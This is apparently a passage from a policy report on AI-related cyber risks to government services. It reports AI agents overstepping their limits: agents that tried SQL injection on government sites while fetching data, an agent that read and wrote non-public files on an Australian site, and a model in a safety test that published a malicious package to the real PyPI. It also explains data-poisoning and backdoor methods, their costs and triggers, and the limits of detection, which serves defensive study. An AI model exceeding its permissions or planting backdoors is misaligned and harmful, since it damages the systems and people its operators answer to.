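According to techUK, the NCSC has seen attackers use AI in real attacks but has found no case in which AI made a new kind of attack possible. CISA similarly said the frameworks increase the speed of attacks, the number of organisations attacked and the variety of paths attackers try, but do not change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target.

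The published cases mostly support this. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* divides the operation into phases that would describe a human team's work equally well: choosing targets, mapping their systems, finding flaws, collecting credentials, moving between machines and taking data.

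In May 2026 Google's threat researchers identified a working attack that a criminal group had developed with AI to exploit a previously unknown software flaw. Google alerted the supplier and averted a potential large-scale attack, according to ExecutiveBiz. Attacks on unknown flaws existed long before AI, but this case shows that attackers can use AI to find new flaws as well as exploit old ones. Agencies cannot patch these new flaws until a fix is available.

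The NCSC's finding is also limited to AI use that investigators could recognise. A phishing email written by a model looks much like one written by a person, and victims seldom recover the attacker's tools. The NCSC's annual review ends in August 2026, before what the agency has since described as a significant increase in AI-assisted attacks. In the later cases, automated probing made some services unavailable and led to breaches of some systems, but again through known flaws, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026).

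Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, blames vulnerabilities that organisations "tolerated for far too long", as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reports. Whether the techniques are new matters in practice because agencies already know most of the remedies for old ones. But a remedy that relied on a person responding within a day can fail against the same technique when the attack takes three hours.

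### The July 2026 attack on Taiwan

The most detailed public account of AI agents breaking into a government comes from Dream, an Israeli security company that says it recovered the attackers' working files, about 1,400 in all. From these, Dream reconstructed 12 waves of attacks over roughly four days in early July 2026, in which up to eight agents worked in parallel, each on its own target or technique. According to Dream's account in SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, the agents mapped 21 connected government systems, cracked 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records.

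Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed part of Dream's findings the day after Dream published them. The ministry said that overseas hackers had used AI agents against government agencies in July, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). The figures for accounts and records still come only from Dream, which declined to share its data with Reuters or to name the government concerned. The Financial Times identified the targets as Taiwanese. Dream also has a commercial interest because it works with governments and critical infrastructure organisations, according to SecurityBrief Asia.

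Accounts differ on how independent the agents were. SecureWorld's headline calls the attack "fully autonomous", whereas CyberScoop quotes Dream as calling it "near-autonomous". The ministry described a mixture of manual work and AI assistance. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep pointed out that a person still had to choose the victim and set the objective, according to CNA's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*. CyberScoop also calls this the first publicly known autonomous AI hack to hit a government target, but the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 also targeted government agencies. Which counts as the first depends on how much human direction an autonomous attack can involve.

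Retellings also made the damage sound worse. CNA, using Reuters' text, reports that the agents scanned Taiwan's nuclear safety agency for vulnerabilities. ExecutiveBiz says the compromise "affected" that agency and at least seven energy companies. A scan is an attack attempt that can end without anyone getting in, so saying the agency was "affected" requires stronger evidence than a scan.

A human team could match the work that eight agents did over four days, but the attacker probably needed fewer people, since one capable operator may have been enough. Speed also mattered, because the waves were over before the warnings began. ExecutiveBiz dates the waves to 1–4 July, and Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security began issuing its warnings on 20 July, 16 days after the last wave.

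At the 2025 average rate, the National Security Bureau would have logged about 10.5 million attempts during those four days. Even if the sensors had caught every step of the intrusion, it would have barely changed that total.

### Agents that nobody told to attack

On 17 June 2026, AI agents looking for school statistics sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI systems, believe the agents were trying to answer a question about school counsellors and bullying from a Google benchmark, a standard test of AI models. When the site's security blocked them, the agents tried SQL injection, sending database commands where the site expects ordinary input. TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites* (2026) reports that the attempt failed and the department found no impact.

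Transluce found the same pattern at Library and Archives Canada. An agent made about 900 requests on two days in May and June, apparently looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and then tried SQL injection. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security confirmed that this attempt also failed. Both cases contain hints of OpenAI's ChatGPT, but nobody has confirmed who ran the agents. Transluce cautions that the requests do not imply malicious intent, and whoever set the task probably wanted only the data.

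TechRadar reported that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, read public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server. It is not publicly known how the agent got in or what it wrote. The government said that the agent did not access any individual's medical data and that the system itself was not compromised.

By the definitions used here, a national count would include the failed SQL injections as attack attempts, because a sensor would log them as hostile whatever the agent's purpose. The Australian case would count as a breach because the agent gained access to non-public files without permission, even though the government said the system was not compromised.

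Counting each request as a separate event would be misleading. It would add more than 200,000 events for the American case and about 900 for the Canadian one, although in both an agent seems to have overstepped while looking up an answer. A count of distinct operations would treat the two cases alike.

The attacker is harder to label. Tenable's list of seven incidents between November 2025 and August 2026 includes both AI systems that people deployed to attack and AI systems that escaped their limits. Combining them is useful to a company protecting its servers, which need the same protection from both, but less useful to a government deciding how to respond. The government might impose sanctions over an attack by a foreign intelligence service, but might only need to phone the developer and involve a regulator if an agent escaped its limits.

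National authorities could record each event's result (attempt, incident or breach) separately from the intent behind it (an ordered attack, an agent exceeding its instructions, or unknown). Many cases would start as unknown, because notice can arrive late and a sensor can't read an agent's instructions. The Department of Education received notice of its June case on 25 September, 100 days later. An attacker who is caught could also claim that an agent had misbehaved, so authorities should want evidence from the developer's own records before they classify an intrusion as unintended.

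Britain may soon need such a rule. The government has committed £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit that will monitor and respond to uncontrolled AI bots, while the NCSC continues to handle cyber incidents generally. Unless the two bodies agree on which incidents each will count, an AI agent's break-in at a department could appear in both sets of figures or in neither. Models in AI companies' own security tests have taken unauthorised actions on the open internet, and the best-known case is the July break-in at the model-sharing site Hugging Face. After these incidents, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned in an NCSC statement that detection after the fact "will not be enough". He has called for real-time oversight of such systems.

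### Outages and shared dependencies

An attacker can stop an AI service by flooding it with requests, without breaking into it. Language models are vulnerable to this because generating an answer takes far more computing than serving a web page, so fewer requests can exhaust the available machines. If a benefits office pays by the query, the flood also increases its bill. Caseworkers could still read letters and write decisions without the AI service if the office has kept enough people who know how.

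An intruder who compromises a cloud control system can do more lasting harm. Agencies often keep copies of their systems in two data centres so that one can take over if the other fails. This protects against a fire or a power cut, but an intruder with an administrator's account that controls both sites can delete the copies as easily as the originals.

If a whole data centre is lost, the office's account is safe but the machines are gone. The office can restore its files from a copy elsewhere, if one exists, but it also needs somewhere to run the model, and specialised AI chips may be scarce when every other customer of the building is looking for them too. Rules on where data may go can narrow the choice further. The DWP's telephone contract, for example, requires the supplier to host the system in the UK, so spare capacity abroad would not help.

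Some states appear to be preparing to cause outages of this kind. The NCSC believes that states were behind about three-quarters of recent incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure. Horne warned that adversaries are establishing footholds now that could allow mass disruption in a conflict, and gave as the leading example Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that infiltrated US infrastructure. He also expects states to use the intelligence they gather for warfare, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns* (2026). A foothold does not appear in a count of outages until someone uses it to cause one.

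When organisations share a supplier, one compromise can reach many of them. The FBI's ARTEX warning cites a compromise involving customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, which stores copies of other organisations' data. The compromise gave attackers access to more than 2,250 downstream customers. Thapa and colleagues point out that a map of cables and power lines would miss such links between organisations that share a model or data.

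There is still a good case for sharing a supplier. A large cloud company can afford better security than a small agency, and the NCSC judges that well-resourced organisations will gain most from AI-enabled defence. Suppose 100 benefits offices each run their own system, and each system has a 5% chance of a serious outage in a given year. On average, five offices a year will have one. If all 100 move to a shared provider with a 1% chance of a serious outage, the average falls to one office a year.

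But that average consists of 99 years without a failure and one in which all 100 offices lose their assistants at once. With separate systems, an office that loses its assistant can borrow staff from its neighbours, and claimants wait a few days longer, but the neighbours have no staff to spare when every office is affected.

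## Data poisoning and hidden backdoors

Data poisoning, the altering of a model's training data, may not require a break-in. AI companies train large language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Even the benefits office's several thousand past decisions include letters that outsiders wrote.

### How a few examples can change a model

During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's outputs with the answers in the training examples. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model is on one example, and the program adjusts the weights to make the average loss as small as it can. For weights θ and n examples, the average is:

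L(θ) = [ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ)] ÷ n

Here ℓ₁(θ) is the loss on the first example, ℓ₂(θ) is the loss on the second, and so on. A planted example has the same weight as a genuine one.

For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose c honest documents answer a question one way and p poisoned documents answer it another way. If the model gives the poisoned answer a probability of q and the honest answer 1 − q, its total loss on those documents is:

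−c log(1 − q) − p log q

This is smallest when q = p ÷ (p + c), so the model learns to give each answer about as often as that answer appears in its training documents.

The number of honest documents on the same question therefore matters more than the size of the dataset. Fifty poisoned documents give q = 5% against 950 honest ones, but 83% against 10. If the question contains a string of characters that only the attacker uses, c is zero and the loss is smallest at q = 1, whether the dataset holds a million documents or a billion.

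The program never quite reaches that minimum. It makes many small adjustments, each based on a batch of examples, and a model trained on a string only a few times will not have learned it. If the program goes through the dataset once, each poisoned document contributes to one adjustment no matter how many clean documents there are, so a fixed number of poisoned documents should have a similar effect in a large dataset and a small one. This is a simplification, because developers change the size of the batches and adjustments for larger models, and what a model learns about one subject affects its answers on others.

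The poisoned documents must also agree with one another. If half of them follow the trigger string with one answer and half with the opposite, the model learns to give each answer about half the time. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that neural networks tolerate a great deal of random mislabelling, but that a tiny number of deliberately chosen errors can cause specific mistakes.

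Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a rare trigger. If the model behaves as before on every input without the trigger, its accuracy can fall by no more than the share of test inputs that contain the trigger. For a trigger phrase that occurs in one letter in 10,000, that is at most 0.01 percentage points, and a test on 1,000 past letters would probably not include the phrase.

### Lower quality, false claims and backdoors

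An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything usually has to poison a sizeable share of its training data, because clean examples on every subject counteract the poisoned ones. One method is label flipping, which replaces the correct answers in training examples with wrong ones. Banerjee and Aarne call such attacks sabotage and consider them relatively easy to detect, because the model does worse on standard tests.

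Planting a false claim takes fewer poisoned documents, since the attacker competes only with honest documents about that claim. Any user who asks about it may then get the false answer. Standard tests will miss the problem unless they include a question about the claim.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. The idea goes back to *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained an image classifier to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever the sign had a small sticker on it. The classifier read ordinary signs normally. The backdoor survived when the researchers retrained the classifier for another task, cutting accuracy by an average of 25% when the sticker was present. The attacker in *BadNets* runs the whole training process, as a dishonest contractor might. Someone who can only post text on the web has much less control,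 so later researchers have studied how little control an attacker needs.

### Routes into web-scale data

Carlini and colleagues worked out two ways to get chosen material into a dataset without access to the people who compile it. The first works because many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. Anyone training a model on such a list downloads the pictures, perhaps when the list is years old and some of the domain names have lapsed. An attacker can buy a lapsed domain and put a different picture at the old address.

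The researchers estimated that, at July 2023 prices, $60 a year would buy control of roughly 41,000 images, at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a widely used list of about 400 million. To check that people still downloaded these old lists, they bought lapsed domains that appeared in ten datasets and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of it, and trained a model on the result. In 60% of trials, the model misclassified the targeted picture.

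The $60 figure is now more than three years old and applies to image datasets. Developers of language models more often download a finished copy of web text, so later changes at the original address don't affect them. The second route works against finished copies because the attacker changes the text before it is copied. Wikipedia's operators copied the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, article by article in a fixed order, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when a given article would be copied to within about half an hour. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but 32% of reversals took more than an hour. If an attacker edits an article just before it is copied, the false text stays in that copy permanently.

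Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. Across the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%. They made no edits, and they expect that bans and limits on the rate of editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures. The higher figures in other languages are still a concern for governments that work in less widely spoken languages, because training sets in those languages tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

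Comment sections are a third route. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) followed planted comments through the steps that turn web pages into training text. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The software that extracts text kept 71.9% of planted comments, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these three rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page puts poison into the training set.

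At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents must try about 190,000 pages. But nearly all of those attempts fail because the page has no comments. An attacker who skipped such pages would need only about 6,300 comments, since 250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300. The real number is probably higher, because Graf and colleagues inserted their comments into saved copies of pages and so didn't face the spam filters and login requirements of live sites.

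There is little evidence that anyone has used these routes. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed hands and then served altered images, and found none that seemed malicious. Banerjee and Aarne, however, say that attacks on AI integrity are already happening. Their example is a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories. They say the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 then learned from this text, which let users bypass its safety rules. Their source is an article that the researcher co-wrote, and DeepSeek has not published its training data, so outsiders can't easily confirm that the text had this effect.

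### How many poisoned documents it takes

Until 2025, researchers usually described a poisoning attack by the percentage of training data it required. If that percentage stayed the same as datasets grew, large models would be protected, since 0.1% of an enormous dataset is more than most attackers could write. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

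The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Each model learned from about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, a ratio considered efficient, so larger models learned from more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, and was meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

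The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the percentage fell more than twentyfold without weakening the attack. This fits the argument that when a trigger appears only in poisoned documents, no clean documents counteract what the model learns from them.

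An attacker would more likely want a model to take a harmful action that looks normal than to produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it before the model had learned to follow instructions. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They also did not test models above 13 billion parameters, although the largest commercial models are much bigger.

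*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, an October 2026 follow-up by Hu, Hu and colleagues, addresses both the harmful action and the later training. They built AI agents that type commands into a computer, using models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the models on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, was poisoned, and then put them through three stages of later training on clean data. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was a string of rare punctuation that the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on the computers of a company the attacker wants to target.

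The table gives the share of prompts on which the finished agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries.

| Model size | File path trigger | Rare punctuation trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The 92.7% figure counts an attack as successful if any of 32 tries works, so the success rate per try is lower. If every prompt were equally susceptible, a rate of about 8% per try would produce this result, since 1 − 0.92³² ≈ 93%. That rate would still be serious for an agent that runs thousands of times a day.

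Hu and colleagues also found that the attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were worded. The largest model scored 3.2% with the file path when the documents imitated conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, and 92.7% when they stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note about a routine repair. Developers who screen their data for fake conversations would therefore miss the more effective version. The poisoned models did about as well as the unpoisoned ones on clean tasks.

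The follow-up gives less support to the idea that a few hundred documents are enough for a harmful action. In the largest model, the rare punctuation trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts with 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the 2025 study, and on 0.8% with 50,000. Each result comes from a single training run, so the difference probably means nothing. Hu and colleagues did not report the same test with the file path, the stronger of the two triggers. Their results do show that later training on clean data can't be relied on to remove a backdoor, at least in models of this size with half a million poisoned documents.

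### Medical misinformation and propaganda

False claims in training data can make a model harmful even without a hidden trigger. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced some of The Pile, a public collection of training text, with medical misinformation written by an AI model. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens made models trained on the text more likely to give harmful medical answers. One attack at that level used about 2,000 articles about vaccines, which cost $5 to generate. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard tests of medical knowledge, so a hospital that chose its model by those scores would not have noticed the poisoning.

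The models in that study had at most 4 billion parameters, and the researchers altered the dataset directly instead of trying to get their articles into it through the web. It is unclear whether the effect would be as strong in a much larger model that has been through a commercial developer's full later training. Graf and colleagues found some evidence that it might not be. They planted a preference for one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the largest model favoured the attacker's brand in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After clean instruction training, which teaches a model to answer requests, these figures fell to 54.0% and 51.3%.

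The effect also faded more in larger models. The smallest kept about 40% of the planted preference and the two largest kept under 15%, whereas the backdoors of Hu and colleagues grew stronger with size. One likely reason is that instruction training includes many ordinary questions, so it can correct a general preference, but it never includes the trigger, so it doesn't correct a backdoor. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two teams used different models and training methods.

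The best-known allegation of large-scale poisoning concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages. The sites attract few human readers, which has led some researchers to suspect that they are meant to be picked up by the software that gathers text for AI models. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of 450 responses, and that 56 of the 450 linked to the network's articles.

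Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They found that four chatbots repeated disinformation in 5% of responses and cited the network's sites in 8%, often with a warning that the source was disputed. The chatbots cited these sites mainly when the question was narrow and reputable outlets had written little about the topic. The researchers attribute the problem to these gaps in coverage, which they call data voids, rather than to successful manipulation.

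The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard asked only about claims it knew the network had promoted, and some of its prompts imitated a user who wanted to spread them. Neither figure estimates how often an ordinary user would encounter propaganda.

The two explanations can also be reconciled. By the formula above, 50 false articles have little influence on a subject with 950 accurate ones but can dominate a subject with 10. A propaganda network might therefore have little effect on answers about the war in Ukraine as a whole but a large effect on answers about an invented story set in a single village. Governments can help counter this without access to AI companies by publishing clear, accurate pages on subjects that few others cover.

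Training data may not be the cause. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and one that links to an article has probably just fetched it. In that case the model may have learned nothing false, and the company can fix the problem by blocking the site. Auditors could separate the two causes by asking the same questions with web search turned off.

### Provenance, hashes and filters

A provenance record lists where each training example came from, who supplied it and when. Developers can't tell from the record whether an example is poisoned, but if a source later proves hostile, they can find everything that came from it and retrain the model without that data. Graf and colleagues suggest using such records earlier, to give less weight to pages that let anyone post without logging in. They also suggest that developers filter the comments on a page separately from its main text.

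A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. If the compiler of a dataset publishes a hash for each image, anyone who downloads the images later can reject those that no longer match. After Carlini and colleagues warned the ten datasets' maintainers, six adopted this check. It completely blocks poisoning through lapsed domains, but it can also reject harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have rejected 62% of the available images. Most of those had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing. A hash also gives no protection if the file was already poisoned when the compiler collected it.

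Carlini and colleagues recommend that sites such as Wikipedia wait between copying an article and releasing the copy, so that the release can include corrections moderators make in the meantime. They estimate that extending the wait from five minutes to one day would raise the share of vandalism that moderators undo in time from 50% to 90%.

Filters remove much text, but mostly for reasons unrelated to poison. In tests by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of documents with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of documents with genuine comments. The filters rejected pages with poor writing or little text, and the planted comments made little difference. Some developers also have an AI model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed gibberish and other unnatural poison, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived because a faithful rewrite keeps the meaning.

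A better filter would force the attacker to publish more documents but might not stop the attack. If an attacker needs 250 documents to get past a filter that catches 99%, the attacker can publish 25,000. Automated posting may make that feasible, although a campaign of that size is also easier to notice.

Developers can check a model's answers as well as its training data. Alber and colleagues compared medical answers with a database of known relationships between drugs, diseases and treatments, and caught 91.9% of the harmful content. This works in medicine because experts have already compiled such databases. A benefits office could similarly check answers against rules it can write down exactly, such as income limits, but not against a caseworker's judgement about whether a doctor's note is convincing.

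### Searching a finished model for backdoors

An agency that gets a model from someone else usually can't inspect the training data, so it would like to test the model itself for backdoors. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, spent several years on this problem in its TrojAI programme. Its teams built detectors, and independent testers ran them on models the teams had not seen, some of which had backdoors. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main detection methods.

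Weight analysis checks a model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar models to compare with. In large models, a backdoor's traces are too faint to stand out from the rest of the weights.

In trigger inversion, the tester searches for a small change, such as a patch of pixels or a few words, that pushes the model towards the same output on many different inputs. An ordinary model should need a large change, so a very small one suggests a backdoor. This was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, but it requires far more computing. The search is enormous for language models, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ possible five-token triggers. A trigger can also be a topic or a style of writing, which no list of strings would include. Reese and colleagues conclude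 that the size of today's language models and the subtlety of newer attacks make traditional detection obsolete and computationally infeasible.

The teams also found triggers that nobody had planted. If most of the cows in a model's training images are in fields, the model may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut like a planted backdoor. These "natural trojans" make a detector's warnings harder to interpret. Suppose 10 of 10,000 models on a public site have planted backdoors, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the other models. It will flag 9 models with planted backdoors and about 500 without, so fewer than 2% of its warnings will be for planted backdoors. Some of the 500 may still have a weakness worth fixing.

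Removing a known backdoor is also an unsolved problem. The programme's methods could weaken a backdoor, but defenders could not be sure that they had removed it completely or that the repair had not harmed the model's normal performance. The safest response for an agency is therefore to replace a backdoored model with one trained on data the agency has reason to trust. Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check an agent's actions before it takes them, since every version of their attack ends in a command that a separate program can block.

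### Training on past benefit decisions

The benefits office controls only its own fine-tuning, the further training on past decisions that adapts the model to its work. An attacker can plant a backdoor at that stage with few poisoned examples. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of those 4,500, or 90 examples, was enough for the trigger to work more than 90% of the time. Without the trigger, the models almost never misbehaved.

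Adding more clean training data would not do much to stop a poisoning attack. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters, they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

A claimant would find it hard to supply those examples. She can put an unusual phrase in her letter, but a caseworker decides whether the claim succeeds. If 90 people with valid claims used the phrase, the office would approve them, but their payslips and other evidence would explain the approvals just as well, so the model would be less likely to learn to rely on the phrase. To teach the model that the phrase alone is enough, the attacker needs approvals that the evidence does not support. An insider who can edit the decision records could create 90 of these in an afternoon. An outsider would depend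 on caseworkers approving bad drafts without reading them.

The same thing can happen by accident. Suppose an advice charity helps only people with strong claims, so nearly all claims submitted with its letterhead are approved. The model may learn that the letterhead predicts approval. This accidental association is called a natural trojan, and a fraudster can exploit it by copying the letterhead. If hurried caseworkers approve the resulting drafts, next year's training data will strengthen the association.

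Unlike a company that trains on the web, the office can have people read its whole dataset. Reading 5,000 decisions at three minutes each would take one person 250 hours, or about seven weeks of work. A reader would catch approvals that the evidence doesn't support, but would probably miss an innocent-looking phrase that recurs across dozens of letters. A simple program can find such phrases by counting which appear far more often in approved claims than in refused ones.

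The office can also record who made each decision and whether anyone changed it afterwards, and limit how many examples come from any one caseworker. Hashing the dataset after review would reveal any edits made before training. After training, staff can take claims that the office rightly refused, add letterheads and stock phrases from approved claims, and see whether the model's draft changes. This crude form of trigger inversion is practical because staff can draw phrases from a few thousand letters instead of searching 10²⁵ possible strings.

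Poisoning can also threaten confidentiality. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), a survey of attacks on data and models, cites experiments in which poisoned training data made it much easier to work out whether a particular record was in the training set. In this office, that could reveal that a named person had claimed benefits. The office could avoid this risk, and the risk of poisoned fine-tuning data, by having the assistant retrieve the relevant rules and past decisions instead of fine-tuning it. It would then have to protect the document store from planted text.

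## Compromised models and software in the supply chain

Even if the benefits office does no fine-tuning, it still runs a model and software that other people built. An attacker who alters either before the office installs it can compromise the system without stealing a caseworker's password or sending a letter.

### What the office installs

The base model is a file of weights that an AI company or research group has already trained. The office may add an adapter, a much smaller file of extra weights that tailors the base model to one task, such as summarising doctors' notes. A tokenizer splits text into the fragments that the model processes, and a template puts the office's instructions, the letter and the retrieved papers in the order the model requires. Serving software loads the weights and answers requests. Connectors give the assistant access to the case store and the caseworkers'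 queue. If the office instead queries a model on an AI company's machines, it imports no weights but still needs the connectors and software to send the queries.

All this software relies on packages, which are bundles of reusable code, and most packages rely on other packages. When a plug-in for the code editor Cursor fetched one AI package in March 2026, it also fetched 77 others that the package needed, according to BestHub's *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes*. If the office's assistant uses 80 packages, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a malicious release in a given year, the chance of at least one malicious release that year is 1 − 0.999⁸⁰ ≈ 7.7%.

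Agencies use many of the same packages, so two departments that use different cloud companies and AI suppliers may both install the same malicious release overnight. Batzolis and colleagues treat updates as a separate stage in a model's life partly because updates spread automatically, often without review.

### Model files that run code

Many older models are saved as pickle files, a format built into the Python programming language. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved model, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer that opens the file. Loading the model therefore means running a program written by whoever made the file. An attacker can add instructions that copy passwords while the model still loads and answers questions normally.

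A newer format, safetensors, holds only arrays of numbers and a short description of them, so the software that reads it has nothing to execute. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, makes safetensors the default where it can, but a large share of its repositories still contain pickle files.

Scanners can check these files, but they can miss malicious ones and flag harmless ones. PickleScan, a common tool, looks for known malicious patterns. According to the technology site Tech Jack Solutions, it may have passed some malicious models because it did not look inside certain compressed files. False alarms are also likely, since a harmless pickle file may call functions for legitimate reasons. A count of "unsafe" files on a hub therefore has the same weakness as a national count of attack attempts. It could cover every file in a risky format, every file that matches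 a suspicious pattern, or only the files analysts have confirmed as malicious.

A repository can be dangerous even if all its files pass the scan. In May 2026, a fake OpenAI repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending, Delivered Rust Infostealer* (2026) explains that a script in the repository downloaded the malicious program from another server when it ran, so a scan of the stored files would have missed it. Hugging Face removed the repository after the security company HiddenLayer reported it, and promised to review how the trending list works.

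### The hijacking of LiteLLM

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that lets software send requests to many language models through one interface. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy, an open-source security scanner, in the automated system that builds and publishes their releases. Attackers had compromised Trivy on 19 March, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). Through Trivy, they obtained a publishing token, which the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry for Python software, accepts as proof that an upload comes from the developer.

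PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms that the malware ran on installation, collected credentials and files, and sent them to a remote server. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) attributed the attack to a group called TeamPCP. The malware looked for cryptocurrency wallets as well as passwords, which suggests that the group wanted money.

LiteLLM's public source code on GitHub was clean throughout the attack, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post by the software company Mozilla.ai. The attackers changed only the packaged version that users install, so reading the code on GitHub would not have revealed the malware. According to the post, LiteLLM was a valuable target because it handles an organisation's credentials for every language model the organisation uses. For a benefits office, though, losing the cloud credentials would be worse, because they could lead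 to the case files. *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the malware also included tools for spreading through a cluster of servers and a backdoor for returning later.

Published accounts disagree about how long the malicious LiteLLM versions were available. The versions appeared from 10:39 UTC, and the security company Integrity360 says PyPI blocked downloads at 13:38, almost three hours later. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* also gives about three hours. BestHub puts the block at 11:25, after 46 minutes. Three hours seems more likely, because in Integrity360's timeline researchers didn't discover the malware until 11:48. LiteLLM told users to suspect any installation up to 16:00, according to VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions*. That is a sensible safety margin,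 but it doesn't show that downloads continued until then.

The number of victims is even less certain. LiteLLM has more than 95 million downloads a month, or about 400,000 every three hours, but many of those would have been older, clean versions. BestHub counts 46,996 downloads in its 46-minute window, a rate that would give about 180,000 in three hours. The number of organisations affected was probably far lower, because an automated system may download the same package many times a day.

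A bug in the attackers' malware helped expose them. The malware kept starting copies of itself until it crashed a computer at FutureSearch, whose researchers then investigated. According to Integrity360, the attackers flooded the public report of the problem with spam and used stolen maintainer accounts to close it. Without the bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for longer.

### A malicious package from a safety test

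A malicious package can do damage even if it has no existing users. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company. The model found instructions telling the company's staff to install a package that did not exist on PyPI, so it wrote a malicious package and published it under that name. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but the test machine was online because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that ran it, and the package went to the real PyPI.

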